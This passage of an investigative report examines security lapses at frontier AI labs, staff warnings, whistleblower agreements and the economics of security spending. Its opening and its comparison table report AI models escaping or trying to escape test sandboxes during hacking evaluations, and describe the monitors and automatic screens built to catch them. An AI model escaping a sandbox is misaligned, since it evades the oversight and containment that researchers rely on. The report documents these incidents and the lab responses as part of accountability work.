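Anthropic paused external tests of its unreleased models' hacking skill, and briefly paused its own. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks used to train a model, for several weeks. Before restarting its own tests, it installed an automatic screen that blocks a model's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. At OpenAI in June, on-call staff had looked at an alert and let the test continue. Anthropic's screen doesn't rely on staff to stop the test, but it has to recognise the escape attempt.

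Outside testers now have to follow similar rules if they use versions of the models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic asks them to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is closed, and to confirm that each task can be solved. Anthropic also said it was planning an independent review with METR.

Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to the July incidents, because they happened in somebody else's environment. In the same post, it calls the incidents a failure of operational security and admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. The statements are compatible if "internal" means Anthropic's own network. But Anthropic chose to hand over models with their safeguards off, which made it responsible for checking where they would run.

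One admission in the post resembles an ignored staff warning, although the warnings came from software. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged faulty ones for human review, but reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

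### The Cathedral intrusion

Researchers at Cathedral Systems, a security start-up in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, tried for several days to break into Anthropic without success. The start-up's AI agents then found a way in after less than 12 hours, through flaws in other companies' business software, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Cathedral reported its findings to Anthropic in early October 2026, according to Inc. Russia, which cited a Washington Post story. The findings became public late that month, hours after Anthropic had filed to list its shares, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi*.

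The two companies disagree about how serious it was. Cathedral said its agents had found paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, including discussions of advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details for some customers and partners and basic account records. It said Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights or users' conversations with Claude. Big Bang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026) noted that Anthropic did not confirm the categories of data on Cathedral's list.

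The Slack messages matter most because a lab can keep its weights safe and still lose algorithmic secrets through its chat system. Outsiders cannot judge whether that happened here without knowing which channels Cathedral could read.

Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company said it shut off the access the same day. It disconnected the affected services until their suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

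Cathedral sells security services and has contracts with three federal agencies, so it gains from publicity about a break-in at a famous company. Alex Stamos, the CISO of Cognition, another AI start-up, gave a more detached opinion. According to Inc. Russia, he studied the findings, called them serious, and said they showed a gap in Anthropic's work with outside software suppliers.

Both this intrusion and the incidents of 30 July began where Anthropic's systems connected to another party's. Most of the improvements Anthropic lists from April concern its own accounts, clusters and internal services. An employee could have pointed out this imbalance, but there is no public evidence that anyone did.

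### A delay without an incident

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, as Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported. Pre-training, normally the first stage of building a model, moves from November to January. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that the company would use the time to better protect its model weights and improve its alignment standards, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. Anthropic is moving dozens of employees from model development to work such as cybersecurity and monitoring, and may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

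Amodei described the decision as precautionary and said that no incident or well-founded concern had prompted it. Taken literally, this means the decision wasn't a response to a staff warning that management found convincing. But the announcement came about a month after the Cathedral story, and Anthropic had already listed security in its Frontier Safety Roadmap among the areas it had to "quickly and dramatically improve". The decision is still a public example of a lab postponing a model partly to protect weights, even though no theft of weights had prompted the delay.

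### Google

Most of the evidence on Google comes from the trial of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined the company in 2019. His case shows in unusual detail how an insider can get documents past a large company's controls.

Ding copied text and diagrams from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files, and uploaded those to a personal cloud account. According to Eslinger's *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told* (2026), a Google security manager testified that this removed the information identifying Google as the source. The government counted 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News. The trial focused on 105 of them, which described Google's AI chips and how it connects them into supercomputers.

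The uploads ran from May 2022 to the following spring. Google became suspicious only in December 2023, after it learned that Ding had given a public talk about his own start-up at a Chinese technology conference, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). It cut off his network access and found the uploads when it searched his past network activity, according to Fisher Phillips' *Google Engineer Who Stole AI Trade Secrets Gets Guilty Verdict*. Google therefore had a record of the theft but apparently did not look at it until about 19 months after the first upload.

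A person might have noticed sooner. Prosecutors said that Ding asked his former intern to swipe Ding's badge at Google's headquarters while Ding was in China, to make it look as if he were at work. Such a request is odd enough to mention to a manager or the security team, even if the person asked doesn't know the reason for it.

A trade secret is legally protected only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, and Ding's lawyers argued that Google had not. They said that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents and that some of the documents carried no confidentiality notice. One lawyer told the jury that "no one seemed to know what the system was" for confidentiality labels, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

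The jury convicted Ding despite these arguments for an acquittal. The law firm Fisher Phillips writes that the court considered Google's measures reasonable, a modest standard that the firm describes as basic, good-faith protection. A company can meet that standard and still fall short of what RAND recommends for protecting against insiders.

In January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August, writing that the evidence did not show beyond a reasonable doubt that Ding "knew or intended" to benefit the Chinese government at the time, as quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The trade-secret convictions stand, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.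 MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported in October that Ding is appealing. The case is therefore good evidence of insider theft at a frontier lab but much weaker evidence of spying for a state.

The Ding case is not evidence that Google ignored a warning. Bloomberg Government's reports on the opening and close of the trial don't mention any colleague who complained about document access or about Ding. Gladstone spoke to staff at Google DeepMind but published nothing that a reader could attribute to them.

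In written testimony to Congress for Google, Hansen (2025) described the company's security in general terms, saying that it secures every part of its AI, including data, infrastructure, applications and models, under a set of practices called the Secure AI Framework. In 2023 Google DeepMind told members of the House of Representatives that it was rethinking how it published research because of concerns about China, according to The Washington Times. Limiting publication protects secrets from readers outside the company, but it would not have stopped Ding, who already had access.

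### Meta

Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, has said publicly that he repeatedly warned executives and that Meta retaliated against him. Meta denies retaliating. His lawsuit concerns WhatsApp users' data, not model weights or the teams that train Meta's AI.

Baig sued in September 2025. *Breaking Down the WhatsApp Whistleblower Lawsuit* (Hendrix, 2025) describes his complaint, which begins with a test attack on WhatsApp's systems in 2021, soon after he joined. He says the test revealed that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to personal data and could copy it without leaving a trace. In October 2022, he allegedly told WhatsApp's senior leaders about six serious failures. These included failures to keep a full list of the user data the company collected, to monitor who looked at it, and to stop hijackers from taking over about 100,000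 accounts a day.

Baig says he then faced two years of worsening treatment, including lower performance ratings and interference with his projects. He wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and the company's general counsel, claiming that the central security team had falsified reports to hide decisions not to fix certain risks of data theft. If that were true, executives would have been relying on reports that hid risks they were supposed to weigh.

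Jennifer Gibson of the nonprofit Psst.org, the lawyer for an ousted WhatsApp security executive who sued Meta, said the company could have fixed the problems he reported but chose to "attack the messenger", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing*.

In March 2026 a judge dismissed Baig's retaliation suit against Meta but let him file again. She found that he had not adequately alleged that he had reported violations of securities regulators' rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). By September, part of his revised suit had survived, as Berg reported in *Meta Trims But Can't End Cybersecurity Pro's Retaliation Suit* (2026).

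In October Meta asked the court to end the case for good, arguing that Baig had still not shown that the managers he blames knew of his protected reports (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*). On 27 November a judge ruled that Meta and three executives must face a retaliation claim, because Baig had plausibly alleged that they knew of or suspected his reports (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Must Face Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit*).

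"Plausibly" matters because a judge at this stage asks whether Baig's claims would amount to a violation if they were true, and does not decide whether they are. If the case goes further, the two sides may have to exchange internal documents, which could show what Baig wrote and how his managers replied. The case would still be a poor guide to Meta's AI teams, which guard different assets from Baig's team and may have different managers, although Zuckerberg heads both.

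### xAI and the comparison between labs

Much less is known about xAI. TIME did not name it among the labs whose employees spoke to Gladstone, and it was not involved in any of the incidents or court cases described above. It is not known whether xAI's staff have warned of weak security or, if they have, how its executives responded. An auditor would have to start with confidential interviews and the company's risk register, if it keeps one.

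Overly broad access to internal material is a recurring concern at these companies. OpenAI's staff complained that too many people could read the code. Ding's lawyers made a similar complaint about Google's documents, as did Baig about WhatsApp's data. Anthropic found enough unnecessary access in its own systems to make reducing it part of the April effort. Culture is probably part of the reason. AI research grew out of universities, where people discuss their work freely, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that openness to attract staff and encourage new ideas, as Reuters noted in the story carried by NDTV. Executives who restrict access therefore lose some of the openness that researchers value and slow the work somewhat.

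Reporters have documented delay and refusal at OpenAI, and Baig alleges something worse at WhatsApp. Anthropic describes one occasion when it acted proactively on its security team's judgement. This is too little evidence to call ignored warnings an industry-wide habit. It is also too little to treat them as peculiar to OpenAI, because reporters have found far more people willing to talk there.

The table sorts the evidence by lab and leaves out Gladstone's interviews, which cannot be linked to a specific lab. "Not established" means the question is open, not that the lab has a clean record.

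| Lab | Warnings from staff | Security failures that came to light | The company's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | E-mails that reporters saw; years of complaints, mostly from unnamed people | Hugging Face breach; Hacktron's intrusion | Says it takes concerns seriously; paused tests and some training, moved engineers |
| Anthropic | No individual warning established; its security team's judgement in April 2026, by the company's account | Three test incidents disclosed in July; Cathedral's intrusion | Moved about 150 engineers before the July incidents, paused tests after them, later delayed a model |
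| Google | Not established | Ding's theft of trade secrets; models that escaped from tests | Cut off Ding's access; says it secures all parts of its AI |
| Meta | Baig's allegations, about WhatsApp only | Models that escaped from tests; Baig's claims about WhatsApp remain unproven | Denies retaliating against Baig |
| xAI | Not established | Not established | Not established |

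## Why employees do not raise a warning, or do not repeat it

No staff warnings are known at Google or xAI. Employees may not have given any, or managers may have dealt with them quietly. Employees may also have noticed a weakness and said nothing, or mentioned it once and not raised it again. Silence leaves no record, so most of the evidence on it comes from people who eventually spoke, from contracts that reporters obtained and from research in other industries.

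Confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements mainly restrict what employees tell outsiders. An employee who e-mails an executive about a weak sandbox is more likely to worry about losing their job before their shares vest, or about being seen as difficult. But the agreements also affect internal warnings, because an employee who can't credibly take a concern outside the company has few other options if the executive refuses to act.

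### Equity in a private company

Frontier labs pay a large part of their staff's compensation in equity that vests in stages. Anyone who leaves or loses their job before a vesting date usually forfeits the unvested part, so employees have a reason to delay an unwelcome warning until after that date.

Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell, because no stock exchange trades them. Staff can wait for an initial public offering (IPO), when the company lists its shares, but a lockup then normally stops insiders from selling for several months. Otherwise, they have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company buys the shares itself or lets staff sell them to chosen investors. The company decides when a tender offer takes place, who can join it and how much each person can sell.

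In at least two of OpenAI's earlier tender offers, current employees could sell up to $10 million of shares and former employees only $2 million, CNBC reported in June 2024. OpenAI said that everyone now received the same offers at the same price, and that it did not expect to change this. In its next big sale, that December, current staff still had priority and could each sell up to $10 million, while former staff might be allowed to sell less if too many people wanted to sell, according to Fortune (2024). Anyone thinking of resigning to speak freely had to consider that they might wait longer for their money.

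Later sales made many employees less dependent on the company. Particle's news summary *OpenAI Employees Reaped $6.6 Billion in Pre-IPO Stock Sale* reports that more than 600 current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, or around $11 million each on average. CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* reports that OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion more from employees in August 2026. An employee with several million dollars in the bank takes less of a financial risk by annoying an executive. Recent hires are more financially dependent on the company because OpenAI requires staff to hold shares for two years before selling them, according to Particle.

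Roytburg's *‘I’m just stuck’* (2026) reports that Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, had about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until after the IPO and lockup. He called it a "huge proportion" of his net worth. Yet within a day of announcing his departure, he publicly told his former colleagues that the labs were overvalued and that they should sell if they could. Not everyone with locked-up shares stays silent, although Ho was giving an opinion about prices, not revealing a weakness in the company's defences.

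Equity can also discourage criticism without any threat from the company, because a public warning may lower the value of the employee's shares. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over AI safety, left two months before any of his equity would have vested. He said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Colleagues who stayed, and anyone who had left with vested shares, could still gain from a higher valuation.

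### What OpenAI's exit agreements threatened

Until May 2024, OpenAI tied equity that employees had already earned to their silence after they left. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed the terms that month. The exit agreement barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, she wrote in a passage quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. Business Insider quoted Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, calling the threat to take back equity "egregious and unusual".

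Daniel Kokotajlo was one of the few people known to have refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers. In 2023 he had told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company should "pivot to safety". He later told the New York Times that Altman claimed to agree, but that not much changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024. He understood from the exit papers and his correspondence with OpenAI that he would lose his vested equity within 60 days if he did not sign.

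Kokotajlo's equity in OpenAI was worth nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He found it hard to value but estimated that it made up at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He and his wife decided that his freedom to criticise the company mattered more. He told OpenAI that he considered the policy unethical and would not sign, and the company accepted this. His concerns were about the safety of advanced AI in general, but a researcher who resigned over badly protected model weights would have faced the same choice.

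OpenAI reversed the policy within about a week of the Vox report. On 18 May, Altman apologised on X, writing that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" and that he had not known about the threat. On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees in writing that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers, according to a CNBC story carried by NBC Los Angeles. It released former staff from existing clauses unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees.

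How much Altman knew is still disputed. The day before OpenAI wrote to former staff, Vox published incorporation papers for the company that handles OpenAI's equity. The papers were dated April 2023 and had Altman's signature. Business Insider reported that they gave the company wide powers over employees' shares. The signature doesn't prove that Altman had read those passages or remembered them a year later. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge and involvement, according to Fortune (2025). Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and his declaration was part of a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

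Kokotajlo kept his equity, and OpenAI says nobody ever lost any, but people deciding whether to sign in 2022 or 2023 could not have known that. They faced the threat of losing most of what they owned if they refused, and promising to stay silent seemed a small sacrifice by comparison.

### The complaint to the SEC

The exit agreements applied to departing staff, but in the summer of 2024 one or more whistleblowers complained about rules for current staff. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that they asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, to investigate whether OpenAI was illegally restricting what staff could tell regulators. A letter to the SEC's chair on 1 July set out the allegations. Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs*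 (2024) reports allegations that staff had to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and had to give up any reward the government might pay them for it.

A consent rule would be a particular problem for an employee with a security warning. Almost everything such an employee knows is confidential, so they would have to tell the company before reporting it. Executives who had already rejected the warning would then learn that the employee was going over their heads.

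Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has long campaigned against such agreements, took up the complaint. In a letter to Altman dated 1 August, Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions, how many employees had asked since 2023 for permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether the company had granted it. The number of requests would have been especially informative, although a count of zero might mean either that employees had nothing to report or that they were afraid to ask.

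OpenAI and the SEC did not immediately respond to questions about the complaint, according to ABC News. The published accounts contain the whistleblowers' allegations but no SEC finding that OpenAI broke the law.

### What the contracts say now

In May 2024, OpenAI confirmed that it had removed the non-disparagement wording from its standard exit contract, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). Confidentiality duties remain, and Kokotajlo said that although he took on no new obligations when he left, he was still bound by the agreement he signed when he joined. OpenAI also cited its policies on sensitive information when it dismissed the three safety researchers.

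The other labs' current terms are harder to determine. Since January 2026, a California law has limited the confidentiality agreements that the largest AI developers can impose, according to two whistleblower lawyers in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026). They add that the law protects only people who report catastrophic risks. It might well not cover a complaint that too many colleagues can read the source code.

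An employee who wants to know their legal position has to read their employment contract, their equity agreement and any documents the company offers on departure. The equity agreement is easy to overlook, but OpenAI's equity documents gave the company wide powers.

### Agreements that deter even when no court would enforce them

Many broad confidentiality clauses would probably fail in court if a company used them against someone who had reported wrongdoing to the government. They can still deter employees, who may not know this and would have to pay a lawyer to find out. Even an employee who expects to win may not want to spend years being sued.

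The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, examined this effect in *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (March 2026). It interviewed officials from four federal agencies and specialists from six organisations that help whistleblowers or advise on handling reports, including Whistleblower Aid and the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners. Specialists from at least four of the six organisations said that unclear or overly restrictive agreements can discourage people from reporting, because employees may be afraid of breaking an agreement that no court would uphold.

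Some people with useful information for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the four agencies, thought their agreements forbade them to talk to it, and refused to cooperate or held things back. Others helped only after notifying the company under investigation, which some agreements require. FTC officials told GAO that this gives the company time to prepare its answers.

GAO was more cautious than Sayidali and colleagues, who cite its report as having found that sweeping agreements discourage reporting. It chose the six organisations by judgement, reported what their specialists thought, and did not estimate how many reports the agreements prevent. Several of the organisations mostly meet people who have already run into trouble, and none of the published findings is specific to AI labs. The explanation is still convincing, because it only requires employees to be unsure of the law.

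Jeremy Schlatter, who worked at OpenAI in 2017, received an e-mail in 2024 releasing him from his non-disparagement clause. He wanted to say so publicly but noticed that he was still barred from revealing that the clause had existed, so he said nothing until he had asked OpenAI for permission and received it. OpenAI told other people by e-mail only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which left open the possibility that it would enforce it later.

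Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and later founded METR, gave a different reason for holding back. She wrote in 2024 that fear of losing money had never influenced her decisions, so removing the clawback would not have changed much for her. Lawyers had since told her the agreement was probably unenforceable, but it still had some effect because she wanted a reputation for keeping to what she had signed, so that labs would trust her with confidential information. She thought the main obstacles to criticism were confidentiality agreements and the labs' informal power, such as becoming less willing to collaborate with a critic or making life harder for the critic's colleagues.

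Monitoring may also deter people from reporting. Specialists from two organisations told GAO that employers can often see staff communications and may find traces of a report there. Frontier labs have good reason to watch their networks for insiders copying files, but the better they become at this, the harder it may be for employees to believe that a confidential report will stay confidential.

### Doubting that it will do any good

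Even an employee with no shares and a generous contract may decide a warning isn't worth the trouble. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees in fields such as consulting and finance, and 85 per cent said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. The most common reason was fear that others would see them as a complainer or troublemaker, which 30 per cent mentioned. About a quarter thought speaking up would be futile, and slightly fewer feared punishment.

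Forty interviews can't establish how common silence is, and people may remember their motives as more reasonable than they were. But the reasons they gave are ordinary and would apply in a research lab as easily as in a bank. They suggest that a lab could end all formal retaliation and still not hear about many weaknesses, because much of what people feared was what the people they worked with every day would think of them.

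For *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice* (2007), Detert and Burris surveyed 3,149 employees and 223 managers in a restaurant chain. Employees who considered their manager open to ideas were more likely to suggest improvements. Psychological safety, the belief that speaking up will not lead to personal harm, explained much of this link. The manager's behaviour mattered most for the best-performing employees.

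Restaurant work is very different from training AI models, and surveys like these can't fully separate cause from effect. The suggestions were also easier to act on than many security warnings. A restaurant manager can change a rota the same week, while an executive who agrees with a warning about test monitoring may have to delay a release. Staff at a lab may raise a first warning because an executive seems open to it, but they probably won't raise a second if nothing happens afterwards.

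At OpenAI, people agreed with Kokotajlo but little changed, and the two employees who e-mailed executives about test monitoring learned that the schedule came first. After an answer like that, an employee who is considering writing again can roughly predict the reply and risks becoming known as the person who keeps bringing it up. They may also doubt their own judgement, especially if they are a researcher writing about security and the security team has seemed unconcerned.

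### What happens to people who speak

The best-known figures on what happens to whistleblowers come from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), which studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of the cases, and the SEC exposed 7 per cent. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, that person lost their job, quit under pressure or ended up with significantly different duties.

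The last figure probably overstates the danger of raising an ordinary internal warning. It covers a few dozen people at most, all of whom had accused their company of fraud in a case that became public. An employee whose manager thanked them and fixed the problem would not appear in the data. Unlike fraud, a security weakness is usually the result of carelessness, so an executive can admit to it without confessing to a crime.

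AI researchers also have better prospects than most of those employees did, because they are scarce and other companies want them. Markov went from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Ho had his own start-up the day after he left. Dismissal is less likely to leave such people unemployed. This doesn't necessarily help the lab, though, because someone who can find another job in a week may simply resign instead of arguing with executives. Kokotajlo wrote that people at OpenAI began leaving when they realised that the company would not invest much more in safety.

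Being in demand may not protect someone whom employers see as a leaker. Only a handful of frontier labs exist, and their senior people tend to know one another. One specialist told GAO that blacklisting, which keeps a person out of their whole field, does more harm than retaliation by a single employer. There is no good evidence that frontier labs have done this to anyone. Engineers in information security or operations may also be easier to replace than star researchers, and they are often the ones who see how a system is set up.

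Employees notice what happens to colleagues who object. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Leopold Aschenbrenner likewise links his dismissal to his security memo. OpenAI may have had sound reasons in such cases, but remaining staff usually can't see the evidence, and the cautious ones will assume that the person was dismissed for objecting.

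Money can also encourage people to speak. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the fraud cases in health care, where they can win a share of what the government recovers, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. A lab that protects its weights badly has usually not taken money the government could recover, so such a reward would rarely apply.

### The four demands of the "Right to Warn" letter

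On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were of limited use to them, because these protections focus on illegal activity and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked the labs to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not forbid criticism over risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity or other economic benefits.
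2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

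All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, as did two who had left. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed openly and said he had nothing in particular to warn about at his current or former employer.

The letter describes no specific danger at any lab, an omission that Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* raised in its headline. The omission is weak evidence about whether there was much to report, because the signatories were objecting to contracts that prevented them from giving such details.

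OpenAI first responded through a spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, who told the New York Times that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Google declined to comment. Neither company accepted or rejected the individual demands. OpenAI had already met much of the first demand two weeks earlier. The California law now requires certain AI companies to set up anonymous channels, according to Bloomberg Government, which partly meets the second demand.

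### The case for confidentiality

The fourth demand met the most resistance. Joshua Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI, supported whistleblower protection in principle but thought this version would let safety staff disclose whatever they judged necessary. He wrote that leaks from a frontier lab could be "outright dangerous", even if well intended. He also argued that labs had long let their staff voice worries about AI in public on the understanding that they would not reveal confidential information. He thought that if safety researchers broke that understanding, product teams would stop inviting them to meetings, and the researchers would learn of problems later or not at all.

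His first argument is particularly strong for security warnings, because an attacker can use a precise account of a weakness to find it. If someone had publicly described the flaw in OpenAI's discussion forum before the company repaired it, others could have followed Hacktron's route to the code repository. A leaked document may also contain a training method that took years to develop.

The second argument is more doubtful. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had brought her into launch discussions knowing she might delay a release, because they trusted her to be reasonable. But she was describing objections raised inside the company, so her experience doesn't show how colleagues would treat someone who had leaked confidential documents to the press.

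To limit the damage, the signatories accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process existed, should use it first. Their proposal still leaves each employee to decide when that process has failed. An employee who misjudges this could expose a lab's secrets over a weakness that engineers were already repairing.

Much of the conflict disappears if the employee reports to an authority that can keep the details private, and a contract can explicitly allow this. One model is the settlement template from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a US agency that investigates retaliation, which states that nothing in the agreement limits a person's right to give information to the government. OSHA officials told the US Government Accountability Office that the agency will not close a case if the parties agree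 on a settlement with restrictive clauses.

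## How executives weigh a warning against a release date

An executive who receives a security warning has to weigh a possible theft or escape against a certain delay. When the two OpenAI employees e-mailed executives about test monitoring, the executives told them that releasing on time came first, Frenkel and colleagues reported. An executive who gives such an answer may have misjudged the danger. But one who understands the danger may still put the release first, because a breach at a frontier lab could harm many people outside the company, and the company would pay for only part of that harm. More information can change the decision only if the executive has misjudged the danger.

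### The case for keeping to the schedule

No large technology company can act on every warning at once. At Microsoft, the team that assesses reported flaws received hundreds or even thousands of reports a month, former employees told ProPublica, a US nonprofit newsroom, in 2024. If a lab received 300 warnings a month and an engineer needed three working days to check each one (both numbers are invented), checking alone would occupy about 45 engineers full time. Software can do some of this work. AI systems sort almost all of OpenAI's initial security alerts before they reach a human analyst, but people still make the high-impact decisions, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). The same engineers also have planned work, and RAND lists 262 controls for SL3 alone.

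The cost of a delay is also much easier to see than the benefit. A product manager can estimate roughly how much a three-week delay will cost in sales, but nobody can say with confidence how likely a foreign intelligence service is to exploit a particular security gap. If an executive postpones a launch and no attack follows, they usually can't show that the delay prevented one.

Competition makes each week of delay more damaging to a lab. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders can't give up speed for security and that moving fast matters more to them than being secure, "even from our greatest national adversaries", as quoted by NDTV. An executive could sincerely defend this priority, because if a less careful rival takes the lead, one lab's restraint may do little for the public and could leave that lab with less influence and less money for security.

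A lead is worth much less if somebody can copy it, which weakens this argument. A lab that trains faster but leaves its weights and methods exposed may speed up the competitor it fears. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this point in the title of his 2023 memo, "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", which he shared with some of OpenAI's directors.

DePue's "can't" is also too strong. After he left, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security and Anthropic postponed its next training run, so both companies gave up some speed while competition was still intense. His statement is better evidence of how a researcher saw his leaders' priorities in the spring of 2026 than of what a lab can do.

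A stock market listing adds another reason to keep to the schedule. According to the Reuters story carried by NDTV, extra security can slow AI development and might complicate the very large IPOs that OpenAI and Anthropic were planning. A company about to sell shares wants to show investors new products and rising revenue. But a listing also makes a breach more damaging, as Anthropic found when, hours after it had filed to list, Cathedral's intrusion became public. Nick DiCola, a former Microsoft manager, thinks the pressure continues once the shares trade. He told ProPublica that public technology companies "are beholden to the share price".

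Restricting access to documents may also lead good candidates to choose a more open competitor, a loss that security budgets don't include. But the five people who spoke to Reuters said some OpenAI employees have become more worried about openness as AI has grown more capable. A lab that stays too open may therefore lose people too.

These are good reasons to rank warnings and turn some down, but not to leave a warning without a decision or reject a remedy that would take little time or money.

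### How much security is worth buying

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend to protect a set of information. The company chooses an amount of spending, *z*, that makes this expression as large as possible:

[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] *L* − *z*

Here *v* is the chance of a breach if the company spends nothing more, *S* is the chance that remains after it spends *z*, and *L* is the loss from a breach. The part in brackets is the reduction in risk. Multiplying it by *L* gives the loss the company can expect to avoid, and subtracting *z* gives the net benefit.

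Strictly, *v* is the chance that an attack succeeds once somebody tries, and *L* is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that somebody tries. It is reasonable to assume that somebody will try to attack a frontier lab, so *v* is roughly the chance of a successful attack and *L* is roughly the loss it would cause.

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar spent on security reduces the risk by less than the one before. The company should keep spending until one more dollar would reduce its expected loss by exactly one dollar. Beyond that point, additional security costs more than it saves, even though some risk remains.

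Their best-known result is that the best *z* never exceeds about 37 per cent (1/*e*, where *e* is 2.718...) of *vL*, the expected loss without further spending. It is often far lower. Maryland Smith Research (2026), from the business school where Gordon and Loeb developed the model, presents the limit as a practical benchmark for executives.

The limit holds only under certain conditions. Gordon and Loeb proved it for two families of curves describing how spending reduces the chance of a breach. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a 2016 follow-up paper, the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov later extended it to many more. The original proof also assumes that the company can spend in small steps and already has some security, so that new spending brings no large fixed cost. Finally, it assumes that the company is risk-neutral, meaning it treats a 10 per cent chance of losing $10m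 as equal to a certain loss of $1m.

Security work at a lab often doesn't meet the condition about small steps, because a project such as rebuilding a test environment may protect nothing until it is finished. If a rebuild cost $1.5bn and eliminated a $2bn expected loss, the lab should pay for it, even though the cost would be 75 per cent of the loss. An executive therefore can't reject a proposal just because it costs more than 37 per cent of the expected loss.

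A less well-known result is that, in one of the two families, extremely exposed information costs so much to protect that the company does best to spend little or nothing on it and concentrate on moderately exposed information. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a plan to sell part of a business, which can leak through so many people that monitoring them all isn't worth the money. A training method that hundreds of researchers discuss every day may also be too exposed to be worth protecting. But the lab can reduce that exposure by limiting how many people learn the method, as long as it does so before everyone knows it.

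### A worked example

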